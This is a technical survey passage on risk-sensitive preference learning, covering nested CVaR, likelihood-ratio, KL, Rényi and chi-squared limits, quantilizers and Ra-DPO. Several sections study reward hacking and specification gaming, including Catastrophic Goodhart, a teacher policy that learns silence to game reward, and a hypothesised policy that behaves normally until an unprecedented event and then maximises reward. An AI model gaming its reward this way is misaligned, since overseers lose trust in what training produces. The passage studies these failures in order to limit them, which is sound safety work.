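These methods assume that the learner sees a cost at every step. In preference-based learning, a person says which of two complete trajectories is better, so the learner never sees how much each step contributed. The usual model makes the probability of preferring one trajectory a logistic function of the difference between their total rewards.

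Chen and colleagues extended their regret analysis to this kind of feedback by estimating a reward for each step. Zhao, Aguilar Escamill and colleagues (2024), in *RA-PbRL*, object that many different step rewards can produce the same totals. They also object that the method compares the learned policy's trajectory with a random reference trajectory. If regret counts both trajectories, it grows in proportion to the number of runs, because the reference never improves.

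Zhao and colleagues avoid step rewards by treating every history as its own state. In an ordinary MDP, several routes with different costs may lead to the same state. When each state contains its whole history, the states form a tree with only one route to each, so the cost already incurred at each state is fixed.

The calculation can then count the whole cost at the end and none earlier. Let B_t be the cost incurred before step t, C_t the cost of step t and V_t the usual nested value of the remaining costs. Let U_t be the value on the tree. It equals the total cost at the end, and U_t = ρ(U_{t+1}) at every earlier step. Then U_t = V_t + B_t at every point. Zhao and colleagues state this result for rewards, but it works the same way for costs.

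The proof works backward. At the end, no costs remain, so V_T = 0 and U_T = B_T. If the equation holds at step t+1, then

U_t = ρ(V_{t+1} + C_t + B_t) = ρ(C_t + V_{t+1}) + B_t = V_t + B_t

The middle equality follows from translation invariance, because B_t is a known constant at that point in the tree. At the start B_0 = 0, so the two methods give the same value.

For example, suppose a fault costs 10 immediately and is followed by the gamble with a 5% chance of costing 100. At level 0.9, the usual recursion gives the gamble a value of 50, then adds the 10 when it moves back a step. On the tree, the total cost after a fault is 110 with probability 0.05 and 10 otherwise, so its CVaR is 60, which already includes the 10. Splitting the 10 into 4 at the fault and 6 at the end would leave the tree value at 60, because the totals would be the same. The learner can therefore evaluate nested risk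 without knowing how the total divides between steps. The tree recursion also works when the total is not a sum of step costs, as when a rating depends on how the parts of a trajectory fit together.

The drawback is the tree's size. With 4 states, 3 actions and 6 steps, there are about a million full histories. Ordinary dynamic programming is efficient because it merges routes that reach the same state, but the tree keeps those routes separate. In text generation, there are no routes to merge, because the state already contains all the text so far.

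Comparisons alone are also not enough to learn nested risk. Two policies with the same distribution of total reward produce the same pattern of preferences, as Zhao and colleagues note, but their nested CVaRs can differ. The learner must also observe the transitions to find out when uncertainty is resolved. RA-PbRL does this by keeping a set of plausible transition models and a set of plausible reward functions. In each round, it runs the two policies whose values might differ most, among those that could still be optimal, and obtains a comparison, which it uses to narrow both sets.

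Zhao and colleagues give separate regret bounds for the nested and static objectives:

| | Nested CVaR | Static CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| Growth with the number of runs K | √K | √K |
| Dependence on the CVaR level | 1/(1−α) in the transition term | 1/(1−α) |
| Penalty for the rarest reachable state | 1/√w_min | None |
| Penalty for rare trajectory features | Yes | None |

The model calculates the total reward from known quantities called trajectory features. If a feature that matters appears in very few trajectories, the learner gets few chances to estimate its weight. The nested theorem omits √K from the term for learning rewards, but this is probably a misprint, since the matching static term includes it.

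The static bound has no rare-state penalty because static CVaR limits the adversary only once, over the whole trajectory. The static objective is easier to learn in this sense, but both guarantees assume that the learner can find the optimal policy for any given model, which may take a lot of computation.

In a simulated problem with 4 states, 3 actions and 6 steps, RA-PbRL's regret grew steadily at first, then levelled off, under both nested and static CVaR. The results varied more between runs at higher risk levels. Zhao and colleagues also trained a simulated running robot, using 10 million time steps and 10,000 preferences. For this test they replaced the exact algorithm with linear approximations and gradient descent, and generated the preferences from the simulator's rewards instead of asking people. They reported robot results only for static CVaR, so their evidence for learning nested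 CVaR from preferences comes from the 4-state problem.

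## Likelihood ratios to a reference policy and the tail bounds they give

If we limit how much more likely training can make any trajectory, the dual form of CVaR gives an upper bound on the trained policy's expected cost. The limit can apply to single steps or to whole trajectories.

The per-step likelihood ratio for action a in state s is π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s). If the reference model gives a token a probability of 0.02 and the trained model gives it 0.03, the ratio is 1.5. If the trained policy ever takes an action that the reference never takes, the ratio is infinite, so any finite limit on the ratio rules that action out.

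The ratio for a whole trajectory is the product of its per-step ratios. A trajectory's probability is the product of the probabilities of its starting state, each action and each transition. The starting-state and transition probabilities are the same under both policies, so they cancel and only the action ratios remain. For a language model, the trajectory ratio is the probability of the whole response under the trained model divided by its probability under the reference.

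Suppose the trajectory ratio never exceeds M. Adding up the probabilities of all trajectories in which some event happens shows that the event is at most M times as likely as under the reference. The dual form, with 1/(1−α) = M, gives the bound on cost:

E_π[X] ≤ CVaR of X under π_ref at level 1 − 1/M ≤ M × E_ref[X]

The second inequality requires costs that are never negative, and it can be much looser than the first. Suppose the reference policy costs 10 on ordinary runs and 110 on 5% of runs, for an average of 15, and M is 4. Four times the average is 60, but the CVaR at level 0.75 is 30. A policy that raises the share of bad runs from 5% to 20% has an average cost of exactly 30.

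The same reasoning bounds the trained policy's own tail risk. An adversary who can multiply the trained policy's probabilities by up to 10 can multiply the reference policy's by at most 10M. The trained policy's CVaR at level 0.9 is therefore no higher than the reference policy's CVaR over the worst 0.1/M of outcomes.

### What a per-step limit permits

If the limit instead applies to each step, so that no per-step ratio exceeds 1/(1−α), then the trained policy's expected cost is at most the reference policy's nested CVaR at level α, provided that the nested measure covers the draw of the action as well as the transition. The following proof uses only the dual form and the backward recursion, and does not come from a published source.

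Let W_t(s) be the trained policy's expected remaining cost from state s, and V_t(s) the reference policy's nested CVaR from the same state. Both are 0 at the end. Suppose W_{t+1} ≤ V_{t+1} in every state. Then

W_t(s) = E_π[c + W_{t+1}] ≤ E_π[c + V_{t+1}] ≤ CVaR_α(c + V_{t+1}) under π_ref = V_t(s)

The first inequality uses the induction hypothesis for step t+1. The second holds because the CVaR adversary at this step can choose the trained policy's distribution over actions and next states. Under that distribution, the pair (a, s′) has probability π(a|s)P(s′|s,a). Dividing by its probability under the reference cancels the transition term and leaves π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s), which is at most 1/(1−α), as the adversary's constraint requires. Repeating the argument back to the first step completes the proof.

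The bound is exact in the earlier example, where a cost of 100 requires two successive events, each with probability 0.1, provided that both events are the policy's own choices. With a limit of 10 on the trajectory ratio, the policy's expected cost can rise to 10, the static CVaR at level 0.9. With a limit of 10 on the ratio at each step, it can rise to 100, the nested CVaR. The nested CVaR therefore correctly describes how much the expected cost can rise under a per-step limit, although it looked excessive as a judgement about a fixed plan.

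If the second event is outside the policy's control, its probability stays at 0.1 and the expected cost is at most 10. The nested CVaR over actions and transitions is still 100. Applying CVaR only to the sampled action and averaging over transitions gives a tighter bound, which is valid for the same reason. The two versions agree in text generation because the chosen token determines the next state.

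Per-step limits compound quickly. With a limit of 1.01 per token, the ratio for a 1,000-token response can reach 1.01^1000, or about 21,000. An event with a reference probability of one in a million could therefore reach a probability of about 2%. This would require the policy to favour the harmful continuation by the full 1% at every token. At each step the ratios average to 1 under the reference, so the policy must also make other tokens less likely. Consistent pressure towards one kind of response can still have this effect. Guaranteeing a trajectory ratio of at most 10 over 1,000 tokens would require a per-token limit of about 1.0023.

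### Quantilizers

A quantilizer chooses actions under a limit on the likelihood ratio. The designer supplies a reference distribution over actions, such as those a person might take, and a proxy score that imperfectly measures what the designer wants. The quantilizer ranks the actions by score, keeps the top share q of the reference distribution, and samples from that share at random. Each action in the share becomes 1/q times as likely as under the reference distribution, except perhaps one at the boundary, and all other actions have probability 0.

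The CVaR adversary builds its distribution the same way the quantilizer does, but ranks outcomes by cost instead of proxy score. If the actions with the highest scores were also the costliest, the quantilizer's expected cost would equal the reference's CVaR at level 1−q, which is the highest expected cost any proxy can produce.

Jessica Taylor introduced quantilizers in a paper presented in 2016, while working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), she showed that picking from the top tenth of actions has at most 10 times the reference's expected cost, and picking from the top hundredth at most 100 times. She also proved that quantilizers are optimal under such a limit. A ratio limit of 1/q allows each action a probability of at most π_ref(a)/q, so a policy gets the highest expected score by giving the best actions that maximum until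 the probabilities add up to 1. The ratio limit is also necessary, because if a policy exceeds it for even one action, its expected cost exceeds the bound when only that action has a cost.

The factor of 1/q applies to costs that are never negative. *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines what happens if the proxy also misses benefits. Suppose half of the reference's actions have a hidden cost of 1,000 and the other half a hidden benefit of 1,000. The average hidden cost is 0, but a quantilizer with q = 0.5 might keep only the harmful half. The CVaR bound still holds, because the reference's CVaR at level 0.5 is 1,000, but the average doesn't show this risk. Carey shows that if hidden costs and hidden benefits are both unbounded, only the reference policy itself has any guarantee. If only hidden costs are bounded, the best guarantee comes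 from either pure imitation or pure maximisation of the proxy, never from something in between.

Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, using human demonstrations as the reference:

- A car had to climb out of a valley, but the proxy rewarded being far to the right.
- A hopping robot had to move forward, but the proxy rewarded leaning forward.
- A pinball player could score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer did not want.

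The quantilizers had better true performance than pure proxy maximisers on all three tasks. Compared with plain imitation, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 did much better on the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse on the other two, including pinball, the only task for which Taylor's guarantee applies. Carey built the quantilizers by training neural networks on the top-scoring demonstrations without enforcing the ratio limit, so the experiments provide little evidence about the theorem.

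A simple way to limit the likelihood ratio of whole responses is to draw n of them from the reference model and return the one with the highest score. The procedure can return a response only if it is among the n draws, so the response's probability is at most n times what it was under the reference model. This takes a lot of compute when n is large. Building the limit into the model itself is harder, and a commenter on the Forethought newsletter called training a quantilizer an open problem.

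### Quantilizing over many steps

MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Suppose a program buys or sells one share every minute, and the reference policy decides by flipping a coin. A policy that follows a fixed list of trades has a per-step ratio of 2. After 20 minutes, it is certain to have produced a sequence that the reference policy would produce about once in a million runs. If each trade has a separate cost, the expected total can at most double. But if the harm comes from the whole sequence, say because the trades together set off a crash, the expected cost can rise a millionfold.

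Vanessa Kosoy's "quantilal" policies address problems where the unknown cost is a sum of penalties for visiting particular states. The worst possible increase in cost then depends only on how often the policy visits each state relative to the reference policy. A quantilal policy maximises expected reward minus a constant times the largest of these visit ratios. Unlike an ordinary optimal policy, it may have to choose actions at random. *Computing an exact quantilal policy* (Kosoy, 2018) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for finding an exact quantilal policy when the problem discounts later steps at a constant rate.

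In the trading example, with the current trade as the state, the visit ratio never exceeds 2 however long the program runs. The current trade can serve as the state only because the penalty cannot depend on the pattern of earlier trades. If it could, the state would have to include the history. In text generation the state already includes the history, so the visit ratio of a piece of text is the product of its per-token ratios and can again compound with length.

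### KL and Rényi limits

Most training methods for language models control an average of the likelihood ratio π/π_ref but not its maximum. The KL divergence KL(π‖π_ref) is the average log ratio under the trained policy. The Rényi divergence of order 2 is the logarithm of the average ratio under the same policy, and as the order grows, the divergence approaches the logarithm of the largest ratio. For any pair of policies, KL is at most the order-2 divergence, which is at most the largest log ratio, so the same numerical limit is loosest when applied to KL and strictest when applied to the largest log ratio.

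The table gives the highest probability a rare event can have after training. The inequalities behind it are textbook results, but the figures are new calculations.

| Limit | Reference probability of one in a million | Reference probability of one in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence of 1 nat | 9.5% | 5.9% |
| Order-2 Rényi divergence of 1 | 0.13% | 0.0041% |
| Largest ratio of e, about 2.72 | 0.00027% | 0.00000027% |

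A nat is the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms. The last row multiplies each reference probability p by e.

For the Rényi row, the average of the trajectory ratio w under the trained policy equals the average of w² under the reference, so the limit means E_ref[w²] ≤ e. The event's probability under the trained policy is the reference average of w, with w set to 0 outside the event. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most √(e × p), or about 0.165% when p is one in a million. The bound is slightly loose because it assigns all of E_ref[w²] to the event. The other trajectories account for about 1 of it, which leaves 1.72 for the event and lowers the bound to about 0.13%.

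For the KL row, let x be the event's new probability. The policy with the lowest KL divergence that achieves x scales all trajectories in the event by the same factor, x/p, and all other trajectories by (1−x)/(1−p). Hence

KL(π‖π_ref) ≥ x log(x/p) + (1−x) log((1−x)/(1−p))

With p at one in a million and x = 0.095, the first term is about 1.09 and the second about −0.09, which add up to the full nat. For rare events the first term dominates, and it depends on p only logarithmically, so an event a thousand times rarer can still reach a probability of 5.9%.

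The dual form of the entropic risk measure gives the matching bound on cost. For every positive μ,

E_π[X] ≤ (1/μ) log E_ref[exp(μX)] + KL(π‖π_ref)/μ

A KL limit relates to the entropic risk measure much as a likelihood-ratio limit relates to CVaR. The KL bound is useless if large costs are so common under the reference policy that the average of exp(μX) is infinite for every μ > 0.

A per-token KL can also be misleading because divergences add up over a trajectory, so 0.01 nats per token becomes 10 nats over 1,000 tokens. That is enough for a policy to always produce an event that the reference produces once in 22,000 runs.

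### What a KL penalty does at its optimum

Preference training often treats KL as a penalty and maximises E_π[R] − β KL(π‖π_ref), where R is the reward for a whole response. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best policy by setting the derivative for each response y to zero while keeping the probabilities' sum at 1:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z

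Here Z is the average of exp(R/β) under the reference. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the reference as a prior belief and exp(R/β) as evidence, so training resembles updating that prior on learning that the response is good.

If the highest and lowest rewards differ by D, the formula implies that the ratio is at most exp(D/β), because Z is at least exp(lowest reward/β). With D = 1, this bound is about 7.4 for β = 0.5 and about 22,000 for β = 0.1. It applies to the whole response and does not grow with length. However, it is guaranteed only for the exact optimum, and a trained policy that has not reached the optimum may exceed it even if its KL divergence is low.

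It also matters that the KL penalty rewards randomness. It contains a log π_ref term plus a bonus for spreading probability over many responses. An agent that instead adds only a multiple of log π_ref(a) to the proxy score and takes the single best action has a ratio of 1/π_ref(a) for that action, which may be enormous. *When to use quantilization* says that a whole family of methods that mix imitation with optimisation can incur "unbounded loss" because they settle on one action.

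### Heavy-tailed errors in the reward

Developers use KL penalties partly because learned rewards contain errors, which should be small near the reference model's usual outputs. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the penalty can fail if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an extreme error shrinks more slowly than any exponential.

Suppose that under the reference policy the error exceeds t with probability 1/t³. Errors above 1,000 then have a probability of one in a billion and average 1,500. A policy that raises their probability to 1% gains about 15 in average reward, with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats from the reference policy. A policy that instead raises the probability of errors above 100,000 to 0.01% also gains about 15, with a KL divergence of only 0.0024 nats. A policy can achieve any gain with arbitrarily small KL divergence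 if it raises the probability of large enough errors. If the error exceeded t with probability exp(−t), the two corresponding policies would each gain about 10, with a KL divergence of about 10 nats.

When true usefulness is light-tailed, a policy with near-zero KL divergence from the reference is about as useful as the reference. The policy can therefore have an extremely high reward and be no more useful than before. Kwa and colleagues name this after Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

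A limit on the largest ratio prevents this, since the average reward then can't exceed the reference's own tail average. A limit on the chi-squared divergence, E_ref[w²] − 1, also prevents it if the reward has finite variance. Of the two policies that gain 15, the first has a chi-squared divergence of about 100,000 and the second about 10 million, so moving further out increases the divergence.

Kwa and colleagues also give a positive result. If the error is light-tailed and independent of usefulness, and usefulness has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty makes expected usefulness grow without limit. The last step of their proof is circular, but a more direct argument works when the exponential averages are finite. The optimal policy weights each response by exp((usefulness + error)/β), which splits into a factor for usefulness and a factor for error. Because the two are independent,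 the error factor does not affect the distribution of usefulness.

To see which case is realistic, they used two open reward models to score 30,000 random token sequences and then 16,000 sequences from a Llama chat model. The rewards looked roughly normal in most tests, with one ambiguous result on random text. They also searched for sequences with unusually high rewards. Producing the best one 1% of the time would have given a policy a KL divergence of about 13 nats from the reference and raised the average reward by only about 0.02.

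So the search didn't find the catastrophic case in those models, although it covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences. Kwa and colleagues also think real training is more likely to increase both reward and KL than to drive KL to zero. The independence assumption is the reassuring result's weaker part. Leo Gao and colleagues had earlier found that true quality declines when a policy optimises a learned reward too far. Kwa and colleagues suggest that errors and usefulness depend on each other in practice, and light tails don't prevent this dependence.

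### A reference that imitates someone trustworthy

The reference policy is usually an approximation. A language model before preference training imitates the people who wrote its training text, and it is those people's behaviour that a developer has some reason to trust. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a small KL divergence from the imitator is weak evidence that a policy is close to the people.

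Imitation training reduces KL(people‖imitator), which penalises the imitator for making common human behaviour rare but does little to discourage behaviour that people never show. If people never take some action and the imitator takes it with probability 0.001, KL(people‖imitator) is only about 0.001. A KL(people‖imitator) of one nat would allow an event with a probability of one in a million among people to have a probability of 63% under the imitator. If a trained policy is identical to the imitator in the first example, KL(policy‖imitator) is 0 but KL(policy‖people) is infinite.

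Cohen and colleagues' main theorem concerns an idealised imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about the people it imitates and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. One hypothesis is that the people behave normally until some unprecedented event and maximise reward from then on. No data from before the event counts against this hypothesis. If the event and the reward are simple to describe, its program might be only 20 bits longer than the one for normal behaviour, so the imitator gives it about a millionth of the normal program's weight. A trained policy can wait for the event and then switch to maximising reward, which adds roughly 14 nats to its divergence from the imitator, however long it runs afterwards. More training data helps very slowly, because simple unprecedented events keep occurring.

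The argument also applies to ratio limits, but a strict ratio limit protects much better than a KL limit when the reference contains a small amount of something bad. If the imitator gives the reward-maximising hypothesis a weight of one in a million at the time of the event, every trajectory is at most a million times as likely under that hypothesis as under the imitator. A ratio limit of a million therefore permits the switch with certainty. For behaviour that only this hypothesis predicts, a ratio limit of 100 permits the switch with a probability of at most about one in 10,000, while a KL limit of one nat permits it with a probability of 9.5%.

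Cohen and colleagues had a language model, Mixtral, write a student's lines in a conversation while a policy based on the same model played the teacher. The policy earned more reward when the student's replies had a more positive tone, and it had a fixed KL budget for each 256-token episode. With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing, because empty replies from the student counted as neutral and earned a reliable 0.5. The first few silences used most of the budget. After that, the reference model assigned a high probability to more silence, so continuing used almost none. With 10 nats, the policy moved in the same direction with less success. GPT-3.5 judged the original model the better teacher in about 89% of comparisons with the 20-nat policy and 85% with the 10-nat policy.

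In longer conversations with the same total KL budget, silence was about as frequent with 10 nats and more frequent with 20, even though the divergence per token was lower. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should look at total KL instead of KL per token. The evidence comes from a few small runs, one of which they discarded because the policy had not learned enough, and the harm was mild. The experiment does show a policy making a lasting change through a small initial divergence from the reference policy, but it doesn't test the claim that reward-maximising behaviour is especially simple.

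One paper proposes a more pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any still-plausible hypothesis assigns it. If the true hypothesis is among these, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the people it imitates do. Any upper limit on the agent's KL divergence or likelihood ratio relative to the imitator then also holds relative to those people. If the imitator's probabilities add up to less than 1, the agent asks for help with probability equal to the shortfall. When the paper was written, nobody knew how to build a practical version.

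### Chi-squared penalties

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses the chi-squared divergence to guarantee that the true reward improves. It assumes that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of r under the reference policy, and defines reward hacking as optimising the proxy and getting less true reward than the reference policy does.

The guarantee follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Measure both rewards in standard deviations under the reference. The proxy is then r times the true reward plus √(1−r²) times an uncorrelated remainder. No policy can raise the average of the remainder by more than √χ². Therefore

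gain in true reward ≥ [gain in proxy − √((1−r²)χ²)] / r

For example, with r = 0.8 and a chi-squared divergence of 0.25, a proxy gain of 0.5 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.25, but a proxy gain below 0.3 does not guarantee any true gain. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which builds on this framework, gives the corresponding penalty weight as the proxy's standard deviation times √(1−r²), so the penalty is stronger when the proxy is less reliable.

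The divergence here compares how often the two policies visit each state-action pair, as Kosoy's method does for states. In simulated tasks with proxies that agents could exploit, limiting this divergence gave a higher true reward than limiting differences between action probabilities. Chi-squared penalties were less sensitive to their weight than KL penalties and often gave a higher true reward.

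*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) applies a chi-squared penalty to training on preference data. With a well-chosen penalty weight, the trained policy's shortfall relative to a comparison policy is roughly proportional to the estimation error times the square root of a coverage coefficient. The guarantee is therefore strong when the reference model already produces the comparison policy's responses fairly often.

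Both results concern average reward, and a policy can improve on average while making a disaster more likely. The correlation r in principle reflects rare disasters, but a developer who estimates it from 10,000 runs has a 99% chance of never seeing a one-in-a-million event. A chi-squared limit directly restricts the probability of such an event through the square-root bound, though far less tightly than a limit on every ratio does.

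### How good the reference has to be

Each of these bounds is the reference's own risk, multiplied or otherwise enlarged. If the reference produces a harmful response in 1% of runs, a ratio limit of 100 gives a bound of 100%, which guarantees nothing. The bounds also hold separately for each prompt, so a reference that is safe on ordinary requests provides no protection on a prompt written to elicit harmful responses.

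A developer who has seen no harm in n independent runs can be 95% confident that the probability of harm per run is below about 3/n. After 10,000 clean runs of the reference model, this bound is 0.03%. If the trained policy's likelihood ratio to the reference is at most 100, its bound is 3%. Since 10,000 clean runs of the trained policy itself would give a bound of 0.03%, the ratio adds nothing in this case. It helps when the reference has been in use for a long time. After 100 million clean runs of the reference, the trained policy's bound is 3 in a million, and matching that by direct testing would take a million clean runs. The ratio bound is therefore most valuable for a small change to a well-tested policy, provided that the new policy faces the same kinds of prompts and the developer would have noticed the harm.

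No method can give guarantees about untested behaviour without trusting something, which is a fair defence of ratio limits. But a strict limit also blocks improvements. If the reference solves a hard problem once in 1,000 attempts, a policy with a ratio limit of 10 can solve it at most once in 100. The limit applies equally to rare good answers and rare disasters because it depends only on probabilities, not on costs.

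## The sequential risk ratio in preference training

The sequential risk ratio replaces an average log likelihood ratio in preference training with a risk measure at every token. Zhang, Li and colleagues introduced the ratio in *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure* (NeurIPS 2025), as part of a training method called Ra-DPO. They worry that a model that drifts from its reference may lose some of its ability to reason, so they aim more to preserve abilities than to prevent harmful content.

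### Learning from comparisons

In preference data, each record contains a prompt x, a preferred response y_w and a dispreferred response y_l. The Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952, assumes that every response has a reward r(x, y) and that only the difference between two rewards matters:

P(y_w beats y_l) = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(v) = 1/(1 + exp(−v))

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%. A difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%.

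One way to use the data is to train a separate reward model on the comparisons, then optimise the policy against it with a KL penalty. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues proposed in 2023, skips the reward model. It takes the earlier formula for the best policy under a KL penalty and solves it for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log [π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

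The normalising constant Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Replacing π* with the policy in training gives a preference probability of σ(u), where

u = β log [π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log [π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)]

The DPO loss is the average of −log σ(u) over the data. Training lowers it by making the preferred response more likely relative to the dispreferred one, with both measured against the reference policy.

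Zhang and colleagues set β to 0.1. A policy that doubles the probability of y_w and halves that of y_l then has u = 0.14, which corresponds to a predicted 53% chance that raters choose y_w. For that chance to reach 73%, the likelihood ratio of y_w has to be about 22,000 times that of y_l.

### Token-level DPO

The DPO loss depends only on the probabilities of the two complete responses. At each position, however, the model also gives probabilities to tens of thousands of tokens that neither response contains, and the loss ignores how those probabilities change. Token-level DPO (TDPO), which Yongcheng Zeng and colleagues proposed in 2024, adds a term that covers them. With s_t for the prompt plus the first t−1 tokens of the response, the term uses the sequential KL divergence:

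D_SeqKL(x, y) = Σ_t KL(π_ref(·|s_t) ‖ π(·|s_t))

For a fixed response y, the formula compares the two models' full next-token distributions at each position. It averages log π_ref/π under the reference, whereas the KL penalty in DPO's underlying objective averages log π/π_ref under the trained policy.

Zhang and colleagues object that TDPO is still risk-neutral, because it maximises an expected return at each step and its drift term is an average. Ra-DPO follows the same derivation with a risk measure Φ in place of the mean.

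### Deriving Ra-DPO

Preference models use rewards, which are costs with the sign reversed, so a cautious measure gives extra weight to the lowest rewards. Zhang and colleagues require Φ to be translation invariant and concave. Concavity means that a mixture of two prospects scores at least as high as the average of their separate scores, weighted in the same proportions.

A response has one reward for the whole text and no separate reward for each token. Ra-DPO handles this with the tree construction of Zhao and colleagues, in which each state contains all the text so far and the whole reward arrives at the end. Let Q(s, z) be the risk-adjusted value of writing token z in state s and then letting the reference policy write the rest. If z completes the response, Q(s, z) is the reward. Otherwise z leads to a new state s′, and

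Q(s, z) = V(s′), where V(s) = Φ[Q(s, z)] with z drawn from π_ref(·|s)

The first recursion that Zhang and colleagues print averages over tokens and applies Φ only to the value of the next state. Under this transition-only convention, Φ has no effect on text generation. Their later steps instead apply Φ to the draw of the token, as the version here does from the start.

The advantage of a token is A(s, z) = Q(s, z) − V(s), the amount by which it beats the reference policy's risk-adjusted value. In every state, Ra-DPO looks for the policy that maximises

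E[A(s, z)] − β KL(π(·|s) ‖ π_ref(·|s)), with z drawn from π(·|s)

V(s) is the same for every token, so it does not affect the choice. The solution has the same form as in DPO, one token at a time:

π*(z|s) = π_ref(z|s) exp(Q(s, z)/β) / Z(s)

The next step connects advantages to preferences. Along a response, the value after one token is the value before the next, so the sum of the advantages collapses:

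Σ_t A(s_t, y_t) = r(x, y) − V(x)

Both responses start from the same prompt, so they share V(x), and the difference between their rewards equals the difference between their summed advantages. Bradley–Terry therefore applies to the summed advantages. Zhang and colleagues call this the equivalence of Bradley–Terry and the "Regret Preference Model".

What remains is to write the advantage in terms of the policy. Solving the formula for π* gives Q(s, z) = β log [π*(z|s)/π_ref(z|s)] + β log Z(s). The log Z(s) term is a constant in state s, so translation invariance takes it out of Φ, and it cancels. If β can also be taken out of Φ, then

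A(s, y_t) = β log [π*(y_t|s)/π_ref(y_t|s)] − β Φ(log [π*(z|s)/π_ref(z|s)]), with z drawn from π_ref(·|s)

Over a whole response, the first part adds up to the DPO term. Zhang and colleagues rewrite the second part by moving the minus sign inside Φ, which turns the ratio upside down, and they name the sum the sequential risk ratio:

D_SRR(x, y) = Σ_t Φ(log [π_ref(z|s_t)/π(z|s_t)]), with z drawn from π_ref(·|s_t)

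The probability that raters prefer y_w is then σ(u − δ), where

δ = β D_SRR(x, y_l) − β D_SRR(x, y_w)

With the mean as Φ, D_SRR is the sequential KL divergence and the result is TDPO's.

DPO's formula for the same preferences has no δ because it refers to a different optimal policy. DPO's policy maximises reward minus the KL penalty over the whole response. In TDPO and Ra-DPO, the policy chooses each token as though the reference policy would generate everything after it, and δ corrects for the difference. When both responses are one token long, their only state is the prompt, so δ is zero and the Ra-DPO loss equals the DPO loss.

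The sequential risk ratio adds up one-step risk values along a response that is already written. It does not feed later values back into earlier steps, so it is not a nested risk measure, although its derivation uses one. It therefore takes little compute. Both models output a probability for every possible next token, so a program can evaluate Φ exactly at each position, without the extra simulated transitions that Coache and Jaimungal's method needs.

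### The claim of policy improvement

The Ra-DPO objective averages the advantage across tokens drawn from the new policy. Risk enters only through Q and V, which describe the reference policy. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless claim that maximising the objective improves the policy's risk-adjusted value. Their lemma is that if the average advantage of a new policy over an old one is at least zero in every state, the new policy's value is at least as high as the old one's.

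This is true for the mean but false in general for a cautious Φ. Suppose responses have one token, the old policy always earns a reward of 1, and the new policy earns 0 or 10 with equal probability. Let Φ be the average over the worst half of outcomes. The old policy's value is 1 and the new policy's average reward is 5, so the new policy's average advantage is 5 − 1 = 4, but its value is 0. The proof replaces the new policy's risk-adjusted value with its expected reward, so it shows only that the new policy's average reward is at least as high as the old policy's risk-adjusted value.

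The error does not invalidate the loss function, which relies on the closed-form policy and the collapsing sum, but it removes one reason to expect a policy trained this way to have less risk in its own outputs.

### One token worked through

Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens and training has changed their probabilities as follows:

| Token | π_ref | π | log π_ref/π |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0.90 | 0.95 | −0.054 |
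| Uncommon | 0.09 | 0.0499 | 0.590 |
| Rare | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 4.605 |

The log ratio in the last column now plays the part of a cost. It is high for tokens that training has suppressed and negative for tokens that training has made more likely. Its average under the reference is the KL divergence:

0.90 × (−0.054) + 0.09 × 0.590 + 0.01 × 4.605 = 0.05

The rare token has become a hundred times less likely, but its weight of 0.01 keeps its contribution to 0.046.

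When Φ is CVaR at level 0.9, only the worst tenth counts, which consists of the uncommon and rare tokens. Their average is (0.09 × 0.590 + 0.01 × 4.605)/0.1 = 0.99. At level 0.99, the worst hundredth is the rare token alone, and the value is 4.6. For the same change in the policy, the value is therefore about 20 times the KL divergence at level 0.9 and about 90 times at level 0.99.

The entropic measure with μ = 1 is the logarithm of the average of π_ref/π under the reference:

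log(0.90²/0.95 + 0.09²/0.0499 + 0.01²/0.0001) = log(0.853 + 0.162 + 1) = 0.70

The rare token accounts for half of the sum. At μ = 5, 7 and 9, the values that Zhang and colleagues use, the measure is 3.7, 3.9 and 4.1, and the rare token accounts for nearly all of the sum.

For any μ, this entropic version is a Rényi divergence. The Rényi divergence of order r between P and Q is

D_r(P‖Q) = (1/(r − 1)) log E_P[(P/Q)^(r−1)]

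Setting P = π_ref, Q = π and r = 1 + μ gives

D_{1+μ}(π_ref‖π) = (1/μ) log E_ref[(π_ref/π)^μ] = (1/μ) log E_ref[exp(μ log(π_ref/π))]

The last expression is the entropic measure of log π_ref/π, so μ = 1 gives the Rényi divergence of order 2, and μ = 9 gives order 10. The Rényi limits that bound rare events use the opposite direction, D_r(π‖π_ref).

### Which tail the ratio measures

All the values above use the upper tail of log π_ref/π. Whether Ra-DPO also does depends on the step that treats −Φ(X) and Φ(−X) as equal. They are equal when Φ is a mean, but when Φ is CVaR they average over opposite tails of X.

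In the example, log π/π_ref is 0.054 for the common token, −0.590 for the uncommon one and −4.605 for the rare one. The highest tenth of this log ratio under the reference comes entirely from the common token. If Φ averages the highest tenth, then −Φ(log π/π_ref) = −0.054, but Φ(log π_ref/π) = 0.99.

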